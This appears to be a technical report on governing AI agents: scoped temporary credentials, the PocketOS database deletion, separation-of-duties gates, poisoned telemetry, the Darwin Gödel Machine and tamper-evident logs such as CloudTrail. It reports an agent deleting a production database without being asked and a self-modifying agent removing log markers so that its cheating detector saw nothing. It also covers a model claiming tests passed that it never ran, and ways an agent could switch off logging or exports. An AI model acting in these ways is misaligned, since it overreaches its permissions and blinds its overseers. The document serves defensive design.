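This walk-through combines Microsoft's approval procedure with the single-use handles from its engineering account. The documented procedure may be broader than shown here at steps 4 and 6. Microsoft's example of the scope shown to the approver is the address of Azure's general management interface, which covers far more than one service. The engineer's own permissions would still limit what the agent can do with the credential, but an administrator's permissions are usually broad.

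The documentation also conflicts about how long the agent can use a user's permissions. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* states that Azure does not retain them after the operation. According to *Agent Permissions*, Azure stores the user's encrypted token with the approval record, and in a deep investigation the agent reuses it for every operation in that task. Engineers who mean to authorise a single restart should therefore check whether their approval covers the whole investigation.

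Borrowed permissions also make the review harder. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that if an agent uses a person's credential, no one can later tell from the logs whether the agent or the person acted. Microsoft's result message helps by naming the person who granted the permission. But the affected service's records may show only the engineer's name, so the reviewer still needs to read them alongside the agent's log.

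### Control of the issuer

The issuer is the service that creates credentials. Microsoft operates Azure's issuer, and the customer's administrators decide which roles the agent has and who may lend it more. The agent should be able to send the issuer requests but not influence it in any other way, such as by changing its code, policy or record of approvals.

Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a check inside the agent's own process is the weakest kind, because whatever compromises the agent can compromise the check too. In their design, the issuer examines what program is running and where, then issues a credential that lasts for minutes. The issuer revokes access by not issuing another. The system also checks a separate kill switch before every action, for cases where minutes would be too long to wait. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that builds this kind of system, and their paper explains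 the design without measuring how well it works.

If the retailer's agent could renew its own fifteen-minute grant, it could keep the grant for a year by renewing it four times an hour. If it could widen the grant, it might turn permission to restart the order service into permission to change the customer database.

The agent might also use a temporary grant to create a standing privilege. Microsoft's examples of commands the agent can run include one that assigns roles. At ten past two, the agent might propose giving itself a permanent role so that it wouldn't have to wake anyone next time, and the engineer might agree. Her credential would expire as planned, but the role would remain. The retailer should therefore block role-assignment commands in every tool the agent could use to run them, and assign roles through another channel.

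### 8,760 hours and 30 hours

A standing token is valid for 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours a year. If the retailer's agent instead receives ten fifteen-minute grants a month, the total for the year is

10 × ¼ hour × 12 = 30 hours,

and 8,760 / 30 = 292. The agent therefore has the permission for about 292 times fewer hours.

Limiting each grant to one resource reduces the exposure further. If the standing token covers 20 services and each grant covers one, replacing the token with grants cuts exposure from 175,200 service-hours to 30, a factor of 5,840.

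These factors are most useful for estimating the risk from theft at a random moment. If a thief copies everything in the agent's sandbox at a time unrelated to the repairs, there is about a 1 in 292 chance that a grant is active, whereas a standing token would always give the thief a working permission.

Temporary privileges reduce the risk from the agent's own mistakes much less. The agent makes the same ten repairs a month under either arrangement, and it can make a bad decision during any of them. The virtual machine that it deallocated after three checks would have been just as unavailable if the agent's permission had expired a minute later. An attacker who can cause the fault that leads the agent to request a grant can also influence when the agent holds the permission.

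The calculation also leaves out the issuer, which has a standing privilege because it can create credentials at any time. Anyone who compromises the issuer can create them without waiting for a grant. An agent with administrator rights over a shared service could also do this if the service issued credentials. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over a shared service in July 2026. One well-guarded issuer is still easier to protect than dozens of permanent tokens on engineers' laptops, but a breach of the issuer would do more damage.

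### The loss of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* records that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. PocketOS's founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the database's backups were lost too. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that one command deleted both the database and the backups.

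Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own explanation in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. The agent had deleted the database as a step towards fixing something else, though nobody had told it to delete one.

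Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway at first seemed unable to recover the data. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab writes that the backups had only appeared to be unavailable. Railway now also applies the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs.

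The token's broad permissions contributed more to the loss than its long life. The deletion took nine seconds, so a fifteen-minute token with the same permissions would have been enough. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the loss, however long it lasted. Expiry would still have helped if the token had expired after the job somebody created it for, because it would no longer have worked when the agent found it on the disk.

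The delay before permanent deletion is valuable because it works even if someone chose the wrong token. Azure SRE Agent's ban on delete commands is stricter, so people have to make deletions themselves. Railway's customers can still let programs delete things, but they need to notice a mistake within two days.

### Separation of duties and its measured cost

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measures what happens when nobody can both propose and approve an action. This rule closely resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege, and accountants have long used it to stop employees from authorising their own payments.

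His system has four parts. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate made of ordinary software allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor runs approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The planner can describe an action in a fixed format, such as "delete" followed by a full file path, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a shell command. The agent can't write to the gate, its policy or the log.

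Each approval works only once and covers the exact contents of the file that will run. The gate records the file's hash when it approves the action, and the executor will not run the file if its hash has since changed.

Jing built a benchmark of 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks and 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action. Five of the disguised commands could never have run, so he excluded them from the main attack results.

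| Configuration | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four parts | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four parts and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for both the fall from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent and the refused tasks. The gate allowed work in the project folder and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder, so the gate sometimes approved a task that then failed. Six of the 54 ordinary tasks failed, and with so few tasks the true failure rate could plausibly be from 5 to 22 per cent. An engineer could probably reduce it by making the gate and the sandbox allow the same folders.

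If the retailer's agent failed at the same rate, a person would have to take over about one repair in nine. That would be a nuisance during the day, but at ten past two in the morning the checkout could stay closed until somebody woke up.

The figures for the sandbox come from a model of how it should behave. When Jing ran the relevant attacks on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6 per cent) had an effect. This is close to the predicted rate, but the model hadn't predicted that any of these five would succeed. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted folder because the sandbox didn't restrict deletions on a second disk volume. Jing also ran 88 attacks with and without the sandbox, which is a more direct test and better evidence that it matters. The sandbox blocked 45 attacks that otherwise ran.

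His comparison with prompts is less convincing. He told three language models to require approval before dangerous actions, and reports that they permitted between 90 and 100 per cent of the disguised attacks. But he counts a request for approval as permission, because he assumes that an agent working alone would approve itself, so a model that followed its instructions and requested approval still failed the test. He applies the same rule to his gate, but only the models had been told to request approval. The models' results could be considerably better if an Administrator answered the requests, as in Azure's Review mode.

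The tests also found four faults in Jing's own software that reviewing the design had missed. An early version checked only the description of an action, so an attacker could replace the approved file before it ran. Another version accepted the same approval more than once. A third fault caused some legitimate actions to fail, which made the system look stricter. The fourth caused the log to lose about 10 to 31 per cent of its records when several programs wrote to it at once. Jing fixed this by making the programs take turns, which made each write about 4.5 times slower.

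The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who tested the system on one Windows computer, so its exact percentages may not apply to a cloud agent. The faults still matter to anyone building a system of temporary grants, because an approval that someone can reuse or attach to a different action provides little protection.

### Manipulated telemetry

An operations agent decides what to repair by reading telemetry, which includes logs, measurements and alerts. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when an outsider manipulates that telemetry. AIOps is the industry's name for using AI to run IT systems. As with OpenClaw's logs, an attacker may be able to add misleading evidence without logging in.

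The researchers got agents to make harmful repairs in this way. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) gives the example of an agent replacing a software package with an older version that has a known security flaw. An engineer might make the same change for a good reason, since going back to an earlier version is a common fix for a faulty update.

A temporary grant offers little protection against manipulated telemetry. The agent requests permission for a normal repair, and the policy allows it. The engineer sees evidence that supports the request, but the agent took it from that telemetry. The issuer creates a narrow credential, the agent uses it once, and it expires on time. Every step works as intended, but the change leaves the service vulnerable. This can happen even if the engineer reads carefully, so it is a separate problem from approval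 fatigue.

The researchers also tested a defence that cleans telemetry according to its structure before the agent reads it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this blocked the attacks without harming the agents' normal performance. The result covers only the attacks in the study, and attackers may find others. The retailer could also require a check that doesn't use telemetry, such as having the harness compare a proposed package version with a public list of known flaws before asking the engineer to approve it.

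### Whether restriction is only half the answer

Microsoft argues that restriction is "only half the answer" for an agent like this. Its engineers use narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval, which all help. But if a person has to approve every meaningful action, she is still operating the system herself. Microsoft therefore wants to make more actions safe enough to run unattended, by moving the controls to places the agent can't reach.

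The PocketOS case is weak evidence that restriction isn't enough, because the basic restriction was missing. A narrower token would have prevented the loss. Jing's results do support putting controls outside the agent's reach, since the sandbox stopped many attacks that the gate had allowed. But a sandbox is itself a restriction, as are the network limits and single-use handles in Microsoft's design, so much of Microsoft's argument is about where to put restrictions.

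The argument is stronger for the deallocated virtual machine and the manipulated telemetry, where an agent can use a legitimate permission to do the wrong thing. A narrower credential can't prevent this, because the same command may be right or harmful depending on when it is run. Jing's gate can't prevent it either, because it applies fixed rules and doesn't check whether the evidence for a repair is true.

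Microsoft proposes a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions would run without approval, and the others would wait for a person to approve them. The guard would have stopped the deallocation if it had detected that two checks were missing. It would need evidence from a source the attacker couldn't also write to in order to protect against manipulated telemetry. Microsoft calls the guard the least settled part of its design, and its account gives no error rates.

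The more often an agent changes things, the more a customer needs such a guard. Microsoft's agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident, too many for anyone to review properly. The retailer's agent needs ten grants a month, and an engineer can read ten requests carefully. The retailer therefore has little reason to let the agent approve its own repairs, except perhaps for a restart at ten past two.

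## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that rewrites its own code

A self-modifying agent can change its own code, instructions, tools or settings. Coding assistants and operations agents can do their jobs while their own files stay read-only, so engineers can try to block every way these agents could change them. An agent built to improve itself has to change some of its own files, so its developers must decide which parts it may rewrite and keep the rest out of its reach.

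### Schmidhuber's proof requirement

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own software if it first proves that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a proof searcher and a routine for interacting with the outside world. It also has axioms describing its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function, which measures the program's expected future reward.

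The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove things about them. A rewrite can run only after the searcher has proved a statement of the form

u(state if the machine switches now) > u(state if it does not),

where u is the utility function. The right-hand side takes into account every rewrite the machine might find by searching for longer, so the new program has to be better than waiting.

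No part of the software is permanently protected. The machine can rewrite the proof searcher, and it can replace its utility function if the new one is provably better according to the old one. It might delete the proof searcher if repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible, is the most rewarding option. The proof requirement takes the place of the access restrictions used in other systems.

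The proof requirement also makes the machine impractical. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a machine with limited resources cannot benefit from improvements it has no time or memory to prove. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such proofs are impossible in practice for real AI systems. For example, a new testing tool sounds like an improvement to a coding agent, but it may only confuse the model.

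### Testing instead of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change on coding problems instead of proving that it will help. The agent edits its own harness, the Python code around the language model, which includes its tools, prompts and workflow. The model never changes. Zhang and colleagues started with a deliberately simple agent that had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting files.

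The DGM keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one. It then repeats five steps:

1. **Choose.** The DGM picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have produced few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. **Propose.** The parent studies the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. **Write.** The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and implements it in its own code, which produces a new agent.
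4. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more.
5. **Store.** The DGM adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. It discards the others.

Keeping weaker agents turned out to be useful. Two changes in the best agent's line of descent, at rounds 4 and 56, made the agent worse than its parent before later changes improved it.

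### Benchmark gains

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains bugs from real Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The share of tasks it solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on a 50-task sample of Polyglot.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the increase was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. This is probably partly a selection effect, since the highest of many noisy scores usually reflects some luck, whereas the starting agent's score barely changed. The full benchmark therefore gives the better estimate.

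The researchers also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent wrote every change, so the system never got better at modifying itself, and its gains soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always built on the latest working version, so one bad change made later improvements harder. The full DGM outperformed both versions on both benchmarks.

The improvements also carried over to another model and another benchmark. The DGM had used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its SWE-bench run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5 per cent. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score.

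The changes were fairly ordinary ones that a human engineer could have thought of. The DGM learned to view part of a file, to replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The run took about two weeks, and the resulting agent still performed worse than the best closed-source agents of the time.

### Safeguards around the experiment

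Zhang and colleagues ran all the agents in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access. The agents could not modify the host machine. The archive recorded every change, so the researchers could trace where a feature came from and return to an earlier version. They did not deploy any of the agents, and they report no evidence of malicious behaviour.

The paper is less clear about what the agents could edit. Its safety section describes changes as limited to the agent's own Python code, while its ethics statement adds "and evaluation harnesses". This may just be loose wording, but an agent that can edit the program that scores it has an easy way to improve its score.

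The agents could not change how the DGM chose parents or maintained the archive. The researchers attribute this restriction to limited computing power, not safety, and describe lifting it as promising future work. They also suggest creating an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest.

### The deleted log markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the DGM to fix a fault in how its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used tools. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and a result as plain text without calling the tool. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

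To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code write markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that invented a call tended to imitate the markers too, so the detector counted a call as invented if it found markers in the model's own text. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2.0, with the first point for avoiding invented calls and the second for using real tools throughout.

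After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 by legitimate means. Its lineage had first improved the records of tool use, then tried several fixes, such as removing invented tool calls from the model's text.

Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite being told not to change them, and recorded tool use in a different format. The model still invented tool calls, but presumably it no longer had any markers to imitate, so the detector found nothing.

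A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a structured format. I can't tell from this whether the agent was exploiting the score or tidying up the code, and the researchers' protection should not have depended on which it was.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, and found that agents cheated more often when they could see it. But hiding this code could not protect the markers the detector relied on, because the agent's own code wrote them.

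### The condition on W and T

Let W be everything the agent can change, directly or indirectly. An engineer can work this out with the same check for indirect write access that she would use on a coding assistant. Let T be what the developers rely on to judge and restrain the agent:

T = {evaluator, logger, permission store, update mechanism}.

The evaluator includes the programs and test data that produce the score. The logger records what the agent did, the permission store holds its limits, and the update mechanism decides which version to keep and run next. The condition is

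W ∩ T = ∅,

which means that W and T must share no member. The marker experiment broke it in one place:

| Member of T | Position in the experiment | Exposed to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Hidden from the agent while it rewrote itself | No direct change reported, but it relied on the agent's log |
| Logger | Part of the agent's main program | Yes |
| Permission store | Sandbox and time limits around the agent | No, according to the paper |
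| Update mechanism | Fixed rules for choosing parents and storing agents | No, although the agent could change the tools it used to write an update |

One exposed member was enough to make the score wrong. The fixed update rules then made the error worse, because they favour high-scoring agents as parents.

The condition is harder to apply to the evaluator than to the rest of T. An evaluator has to read the agent's work, which may give the agent indirect write access. Developers can limit this risk by treating the agent's work purely as data and letting the evaluator write only a score. They also need an independent record of what happened. In this experiment, a program outside the agent's code could have started the tools and kept its own list of calls. The agent could still have improved the tools, but rewriting its log would not have changed the detector's result.

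An agent that meets the condition by leaving all of T alone can still get a misleading score, because it can learn tricks that work only on the test tasks.

The condition also rules out some improvements that researchers want. Two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also make the procedure for modifying the agent editable, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains across several domains. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). It meets the condition if it can change only its tools. A system that can rewrite the rules for accepting its own updates does not meet it, unless something like Schmidhuber's proof replaces the restriction. Developers could instead let the agent suggest new rules and have a person install them.

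### Safety losses from permitted changes

An agent can also become less safe by changing only what its developers meant it to change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this in four kinds of self-modification: retraining the model, adding to memory, acquiring tools, and rearranging the workflow, the sequence of steps an agent follows.

To test the model itself, the researchers compared systems before and after training on tasks the systems had generated for themselves. Every model trained this way became less safe on the benchmarks, and the researchers found that this could happen even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent that operated a computer also stopped refusing harmful requests and no longer avoided phishing sites.

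To test the effect of memory, the researchers had a coding agent work through SWE-bench for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its input. To test the effect of the workflow, they let an optimiser revise a coding agent's steps over 20 rounds and made the same kind of requests before and after.

| Change | Harmful requests refused, before | After | Harmful requests fulfilled, before | After |
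|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The optimised workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each task and combined them. The combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one.

The memory result doesn't show that the lessons themselves made the model less likely to refuse. A long passage of coding advice might have the same effect even if a person had written it. Comparing the lessons with ordinary advice of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

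In a second memory experiment, closer to the retailer's situation, a simulated service agent handled customers for 100 rounds and remembered their ratings. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

The researchers tested tools in two ways. The first used 25 cases in which an agent could create a tool during a harmless task and reuse it where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5 per cent of these cases ended unsafely. For the second, the researchers planted malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of the six models in this test refused only 7.28 per cent of the 371 samples.

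Access restrictions can prevent some of these losses:

- **Model.** Making the weights read-only prevents the loss but also ends self-training. The DGM's developers accepted this when they kept the model fixed.
- **Memory.** Read-only memory works in the same way. If the agent may still write to memory, a permission check cannot tell a useful lesson from a bad one about refunds.
- **Tools.** An agent that can install only approved tools cannot adopt malicious code from the internet on its own authority. A sandbox limits the damage from a faulty tool the agent wrote itself, but the tool can still misuse any data it is allowed to handle.
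- **Workflow.** Restrictions can freeze the workflow but cannot identify a harmful rearrangement. The retailer's refund limit would still apply whatever order the steps came in.

None of these losses required the agent to alter its evaluator, logger or permissions, so keeping W and T apart would not have prevented them. Separating them would make a safety test more useful, though, because the agent could not remove the test. If the evaluator also measured refusals, the update mechanism could reject a version whose refusal rate had fallen from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent.

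Prompts helped less consistently. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate recovered only to 66.9 per cent. A warning about unsafe projects worked much better, raising the most cautious model's refusals from 7.28 to 69.0 per cent, but it still accepted nearly a third of the malicious samples.

### L3M's rules for passing on authority

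Shao and colleagues also recommend sandboxes, a permanent record of every self-modification, and a way to restore earlier versions. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) combine these measures in a harness built at Amazon for agents that write their own tools. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that also lets people prove theorems about their programs. The harness stores the agents' work and records in Git.

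Each L3M agent has a grant that lists its permissions. When the agent starts, the harness issues a token for each permission, and later operations require the matching token. The tokens are capabilities of the kind Hardy favoured for his compiler. An injected instruction can lead the agent to try a forbidden operation, but it cannot supply the required token.

An agent can start child agents and give them authority, but the harness refuses any request for authority beyond the agent's own. No agent can grant authority to itself, and a person sets the authority of the agent at the top of the tree. Without these rules, an agent with no network access could start a child that had it and ask the child to send the parent's files.

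An agent can also write small programs that become new tools the next time it starts. Each program declares the kinds of access it needs, and the harness offers the program to the agent only if the agent's existing tokens cover that access. The agent can therefore use code it wrote, but the code gives it no new authority.

L3M is stricter about building and running ordinary programs. One party writes the code, a gate approves its exact contents, and a different party must run it.

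### One change from build to rollback

The retailer could use this arrangement to let an agent improve the order look-up tool. A parent agent would start two child agents, a builder and a runner, and give them different grants. A proposed change would go through four stages.

1. **Build.** The builder edits the source code, and the harness saves the old version of each file first. A container with network access downloads the packages that the tool needs, but it cannot see the source. A second container, with no network, reads the source and compiles it. Compiling can itself run code, so this container has to be secure too.
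2. **Approval.** The parent passes the finished program to the runner along with its hash, which would reveal any later change. The retailer could have a person approve the hash at this point instead.
3. **Execution.** The runner starts the approved program in a container with no network. It cannot edit the program or its source, and the program can write only to a new output folder.
4. **Rollback.** If the new tool returns the wrong orders, the retailer discards the output and rewinds the builder to an earlier turn. The harness restores the old files and adds the rewind to the log without erasing what happened.

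Rollback covers only what L3M has saved. It cannot take back a web request or code that the builder has already sent to another server. Git also eventually deletes the saved files when it clears out old data.

L3M uses a stricter gate for Makefiles, which list the commands for building a program. Only a person can approve a Makefile for an agent to run. L3M stores the approval where no agent session can write, and any edit to the Makefile cancels the approval.

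### Proofs, tests and proposals

Eisenach and colleagues are unusually careful to separate what they have proved from what they assume or only propose.

| Part of L3M | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A new child's grant stays within its parent's, and no agent grants to itself | Proved | A person can later widen a grant |
| A new tool uses only approved building blocks | Proved for those it names directly | Full confinement of malicious code rests on argument and tests |
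| The harness can restore an edited file | Proved, assuming Git returns what it stored | Does not cover effects outside the machine |
| A container that has seen private source has no network, and no later stage regains it | Proved for the plan | Assumes the container software follows the plan |
| Separate builder and runner agents | A suggested pattern | L3M does not force anyone to use it |
| Agents that improve other agents or L3M itself | Proposed | No measured gain |

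The theorems cover individual checks, not the whole system. They also depend on the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel and other software working correctly. If a person gives an agent the broadest permission, called wild, the agent can request a shell with no sandbox and could use it to edit its own grant. By default, L3M reviews such a request before running it, but no technical barrier remains if the review approves it.

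The experiments measured how much work the restrictions prevented, not how well they resisted attacks. Each configuration ran Claude Opus 5 three times on each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

| Configuration | Success rate within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks bypassed | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with only undoable or bounded tools | 27.0% |
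| The same, without tools written by the agent | 24.3% |

Removing the shell reduced L3M's successes by about a third. Even with a shell, L3M did much worse than Claude Code. Eisenach and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to an untuned harness. The agent's own tools added less than three percentage points, equivalent to one task in 37, so the test gives little evidence that they help.

A second model can review risky calls, and a person decides only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree. When the researchers turned on this review for shell commands, the two still disagreed on 2.4 per cent of reviewed calls. The success rate hardly changed, but the total number of model calls rose by about 85 per cent.

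Eisenach and colleagues also discuss what would happen if an agent tried to improve L3M itself. The build fails if a change breaks one of the central theorems, but it can succeed if the agent weakens the theorem to suit the change. This is the same weakness as in the marker experiment, because the theorem is part of the evaluator. They would therefore put the theorems and the evaluation criteria under a separate grant that the agent proposing the change does not hold.

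## CloudTrail and agent session records: logs the agent cannot change

A tamper-evident log is designed so that people can detect later changes or deletions. The Darwin Gödel Machine could remove its log markers because its own code wrote them. Most agents never rewrite their own code, but many keep their records in places their tools can access.

A session record usually holds the user's requests, the model's replies, and each tool call with its result. Developers read it to find out why an agent went wrong, so it is a debugging interface as well as evidence. An agent that can edit the record can mislead those developers, intentionally or not.

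### Records under the agent's account and records elsewhere

Suppose the retailer's developer asks her coding assistant to tidy up the order look-up tool, and it deletes a folder of test data she needed. If the harness keeps the session record in her home folder, the assistant can edit it unless a sandbox or a protected path prevents this, because the assistant's commands run under her account. The assistant might also delete the record by accident, for instance if she later asks it to free some disk space. In a September 2026 study of trace tampering, most of the agents tested could alter their local records.

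The harness could instead send each entry to a log server as the event happens. If the server runs under another account and accepts only new entries, neither the assistant nor the developer can change existing ones. The assistant could still get a false entry sent or stop the harness, but the earlier entries would remain.

A remote log protects only the entries that have already left the machine. If the harness sends a batch every five seconds and a command crashes it three seconds after the last batch, the record of those three seconds may be lost, including the command that caused the crash. The harness can avoid this by sending the entry for each tool call and waiting for the server to confirm receipt before running the tool. If each confirmation takes a twentieth of a second, a session with 200 tool calls takes ten seconds longer, which few people would notice.

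The log server also has to verify who is writing to it. A tool that runs outside the sandbox under the developer's account may be able to read the harness's login for the log server and use it to add its own entries. Microsoft's setup for Azure SRE Agent is safer in this respect because it keeps credentials outside the sandbox.

### What Claude Code and Codex keep and export

Claude Code writes a transcript of each session to a text file in the user's .claude folder and deletes it after 30 days by default. Codex keeps similar files in the user's .codex folder. Users need these files to resume earlier conversations, so the harness must be able to read and add to them under the user's own account. The files are convenient for debugging, but they are weak evidence because an agent with that account's permissions could change them.

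Both products can also export events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements to a monitoring service. The export is off until somebody configures it. It covers events such as tool calls and approval decisions, but both vendors omit the text of the user's prompts unless the operator enables it. An investigator at the retailer might learn from the export that a shell command ran at 11:42 with the developer's approval, but need the local transcript to find out what she had asked for.

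Having both records is useful even though they overlap. If a command appears in the export but not in the transcript, someone or something has probably edited the transcript, or the harness failed to write to it.

The export settings also need protection, because an assistant that can switch off the export can keep its actions out of the logs without altering any records. With Claude Code, an organisation can put the export settings in the managed settings.

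### A four-entry hash chain

Moving the log to another account leaves the problem of whoever controls that account. An administrator might alter an entry to hide a mistake, or an intruder might take over the server. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the hash of each entry in the calculation of the next:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i)),

where e(i) is the i-th entry, h(i) is its hash, H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value.

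Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose outputs are far too long to work out by hand. A toy function shows the same behaviour. Let each entry be a refund in pounds, let h(0) be 0, and let

H(a, e) = the last two digits of 7a + e.

The retailer's assistant pays four refunds of £32, £70, £15 and £48. The first hash is 7 × 0 + 32 = 32. The second is 7 × 32 + 70 = 294, which leaves 94. Refunds above £50 need a person's approval, and nobody approved the £70 one, so someone later changes that entry to £50.

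| Entry | Original refund | Original hash | Refund after the edit | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £32 | 32 | £32 | 32 |
| 2 | £70 | 94 | £50 | 74 |
| 3 | £15 | 73 | £15 | 33 |
| 4 | £48 | 59 | £48 | 79 |

Entries three and four are the same as before, but their hashes differ because each calculation starts from the hash above it. If the editor changes only the refund, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 74 and finds 94 in the log. If the editor corrects that hash too, the mismatch moves to entry three, where the auditor gets 33 and finds 73. To remove the mismatch, the editor must replace every hash from the second to the last.

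The toy function would be useless in practice because a refund of £170 in entry two would give the same hash as £70. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody has publicly shown two different inputs that produce the same output.

### Checkpoints held elsewhere

Because the formula for the chain contains no secret, anyone who can write to the whole log can change the £70 refund, recalculate the remaining hashes and leave a chain that passes every internal check. An auditor who sees only the edited log cannot tell that the chain once ended in 59.

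If someone copied the 59 to a place the editor could not reach, she can use that number alone to detect a change to any of the four entries. Such an external copy is called a checkpoint. It can be very small, so a company can store it with an outside party even when the log itself is huge.

A checkpoint protects only the entries before it. Suppose the log server sends the second hash, 94, to another company at 12:00, and the last two refunds happen at 12:10. An intruder who arrives at 12:15 cannot change the £70 refund without contradicting the checkpoint, but he can rewrite both later entries and recalculate their hashes. He can also delete them, since a log that stops at entry two is still a valid chain ending in 94.

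The number of exposed entries depends on how often the server sends a checkpoint. If an agent produces one entry a second, hourly checkpoints leave up to 3,600 entries exposed, and checkpoints every minute leave up to 60. An agent that can trigger a crash or a network fault may be able to lengthen the interval, so a missing checkpoint should raise an alarm.

A checkpoint also can't show whether the entries were accurate when the server received them. If the harness recorded a £70 refund as £50, the chain would preserve the error.

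### CloudTrail's hourly digests

AWS CloudTrail records requests to Amazon's cloud services, such as a request to start a server or delete a database. Amazon creates these records, so if an agent deletes a database and then edits its own transcript, CloudTrail's record of the deletion stays the same.

CloudTrail delivers its log files to a storage area, called a bucket, that the customer chooses. People and programs with the right permissions can change files there, so Amazon offers an integrity check. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* and AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explain how it works:

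1. CloudTrail delivers a log file to the bucket and calculates the file's SHA-256 hash.
2. Every hour, it creates a digest file that lists the log files it delivered in that hour and gives the hash of each.
3. It adds the previous digest's hash and digital signature to the new digest, which links the two.
4. It signs the new digest with a private key and attaches the signature to the file as metadata.
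5. The customer uses the matching public key to check the signature, recalculates the hashes of the log files, and follows the link back to the previous digest.

AWS's sample digest covers the hour from 14:01:31 to 15:01:31. It lists one log file and names the previous digest, which ended at 14:01:31. If somebody has deleted that digest, the customer's software finds that the file is missing.

To sign a digest, CloudTrail builds a string from certain fields of the digest, hashes the string and signs the hash with a key that AWS keeps separate for each region. An intruder who controls the bucket could defeat a plain chain by recalculating every hash, but here he cannot sign the new digests without the key. The hourly interval is also less of a weakness than in the refund example, because CloudTrail hashes each log file on delivery. Somebody who changes the file twenty minutes later, before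 the digest exists, should still leave a mismatch.

No later digest points to the newest one, so deleting it would not break any link. But CloudTrail delivers a digest every hour, with an empty list of log files if nothing happened. Anyone who checks for a digest each hour can therefore notice that one is missing.

### Ways to interrupt CloudTrail's record

The integrity check depends on settings, and an agent with permission to change them could stop the record without forging anything. When somebody turns validation off, the chain of digests breaks after an hour. In AWS's example, a customer disables validation at noon on 2 January and enables it again at noon on 10 January. CloudTrail never creates digests for the log files it delivered in those eight days. The first digest after the break has empty fields where the link to the previous digest would be.

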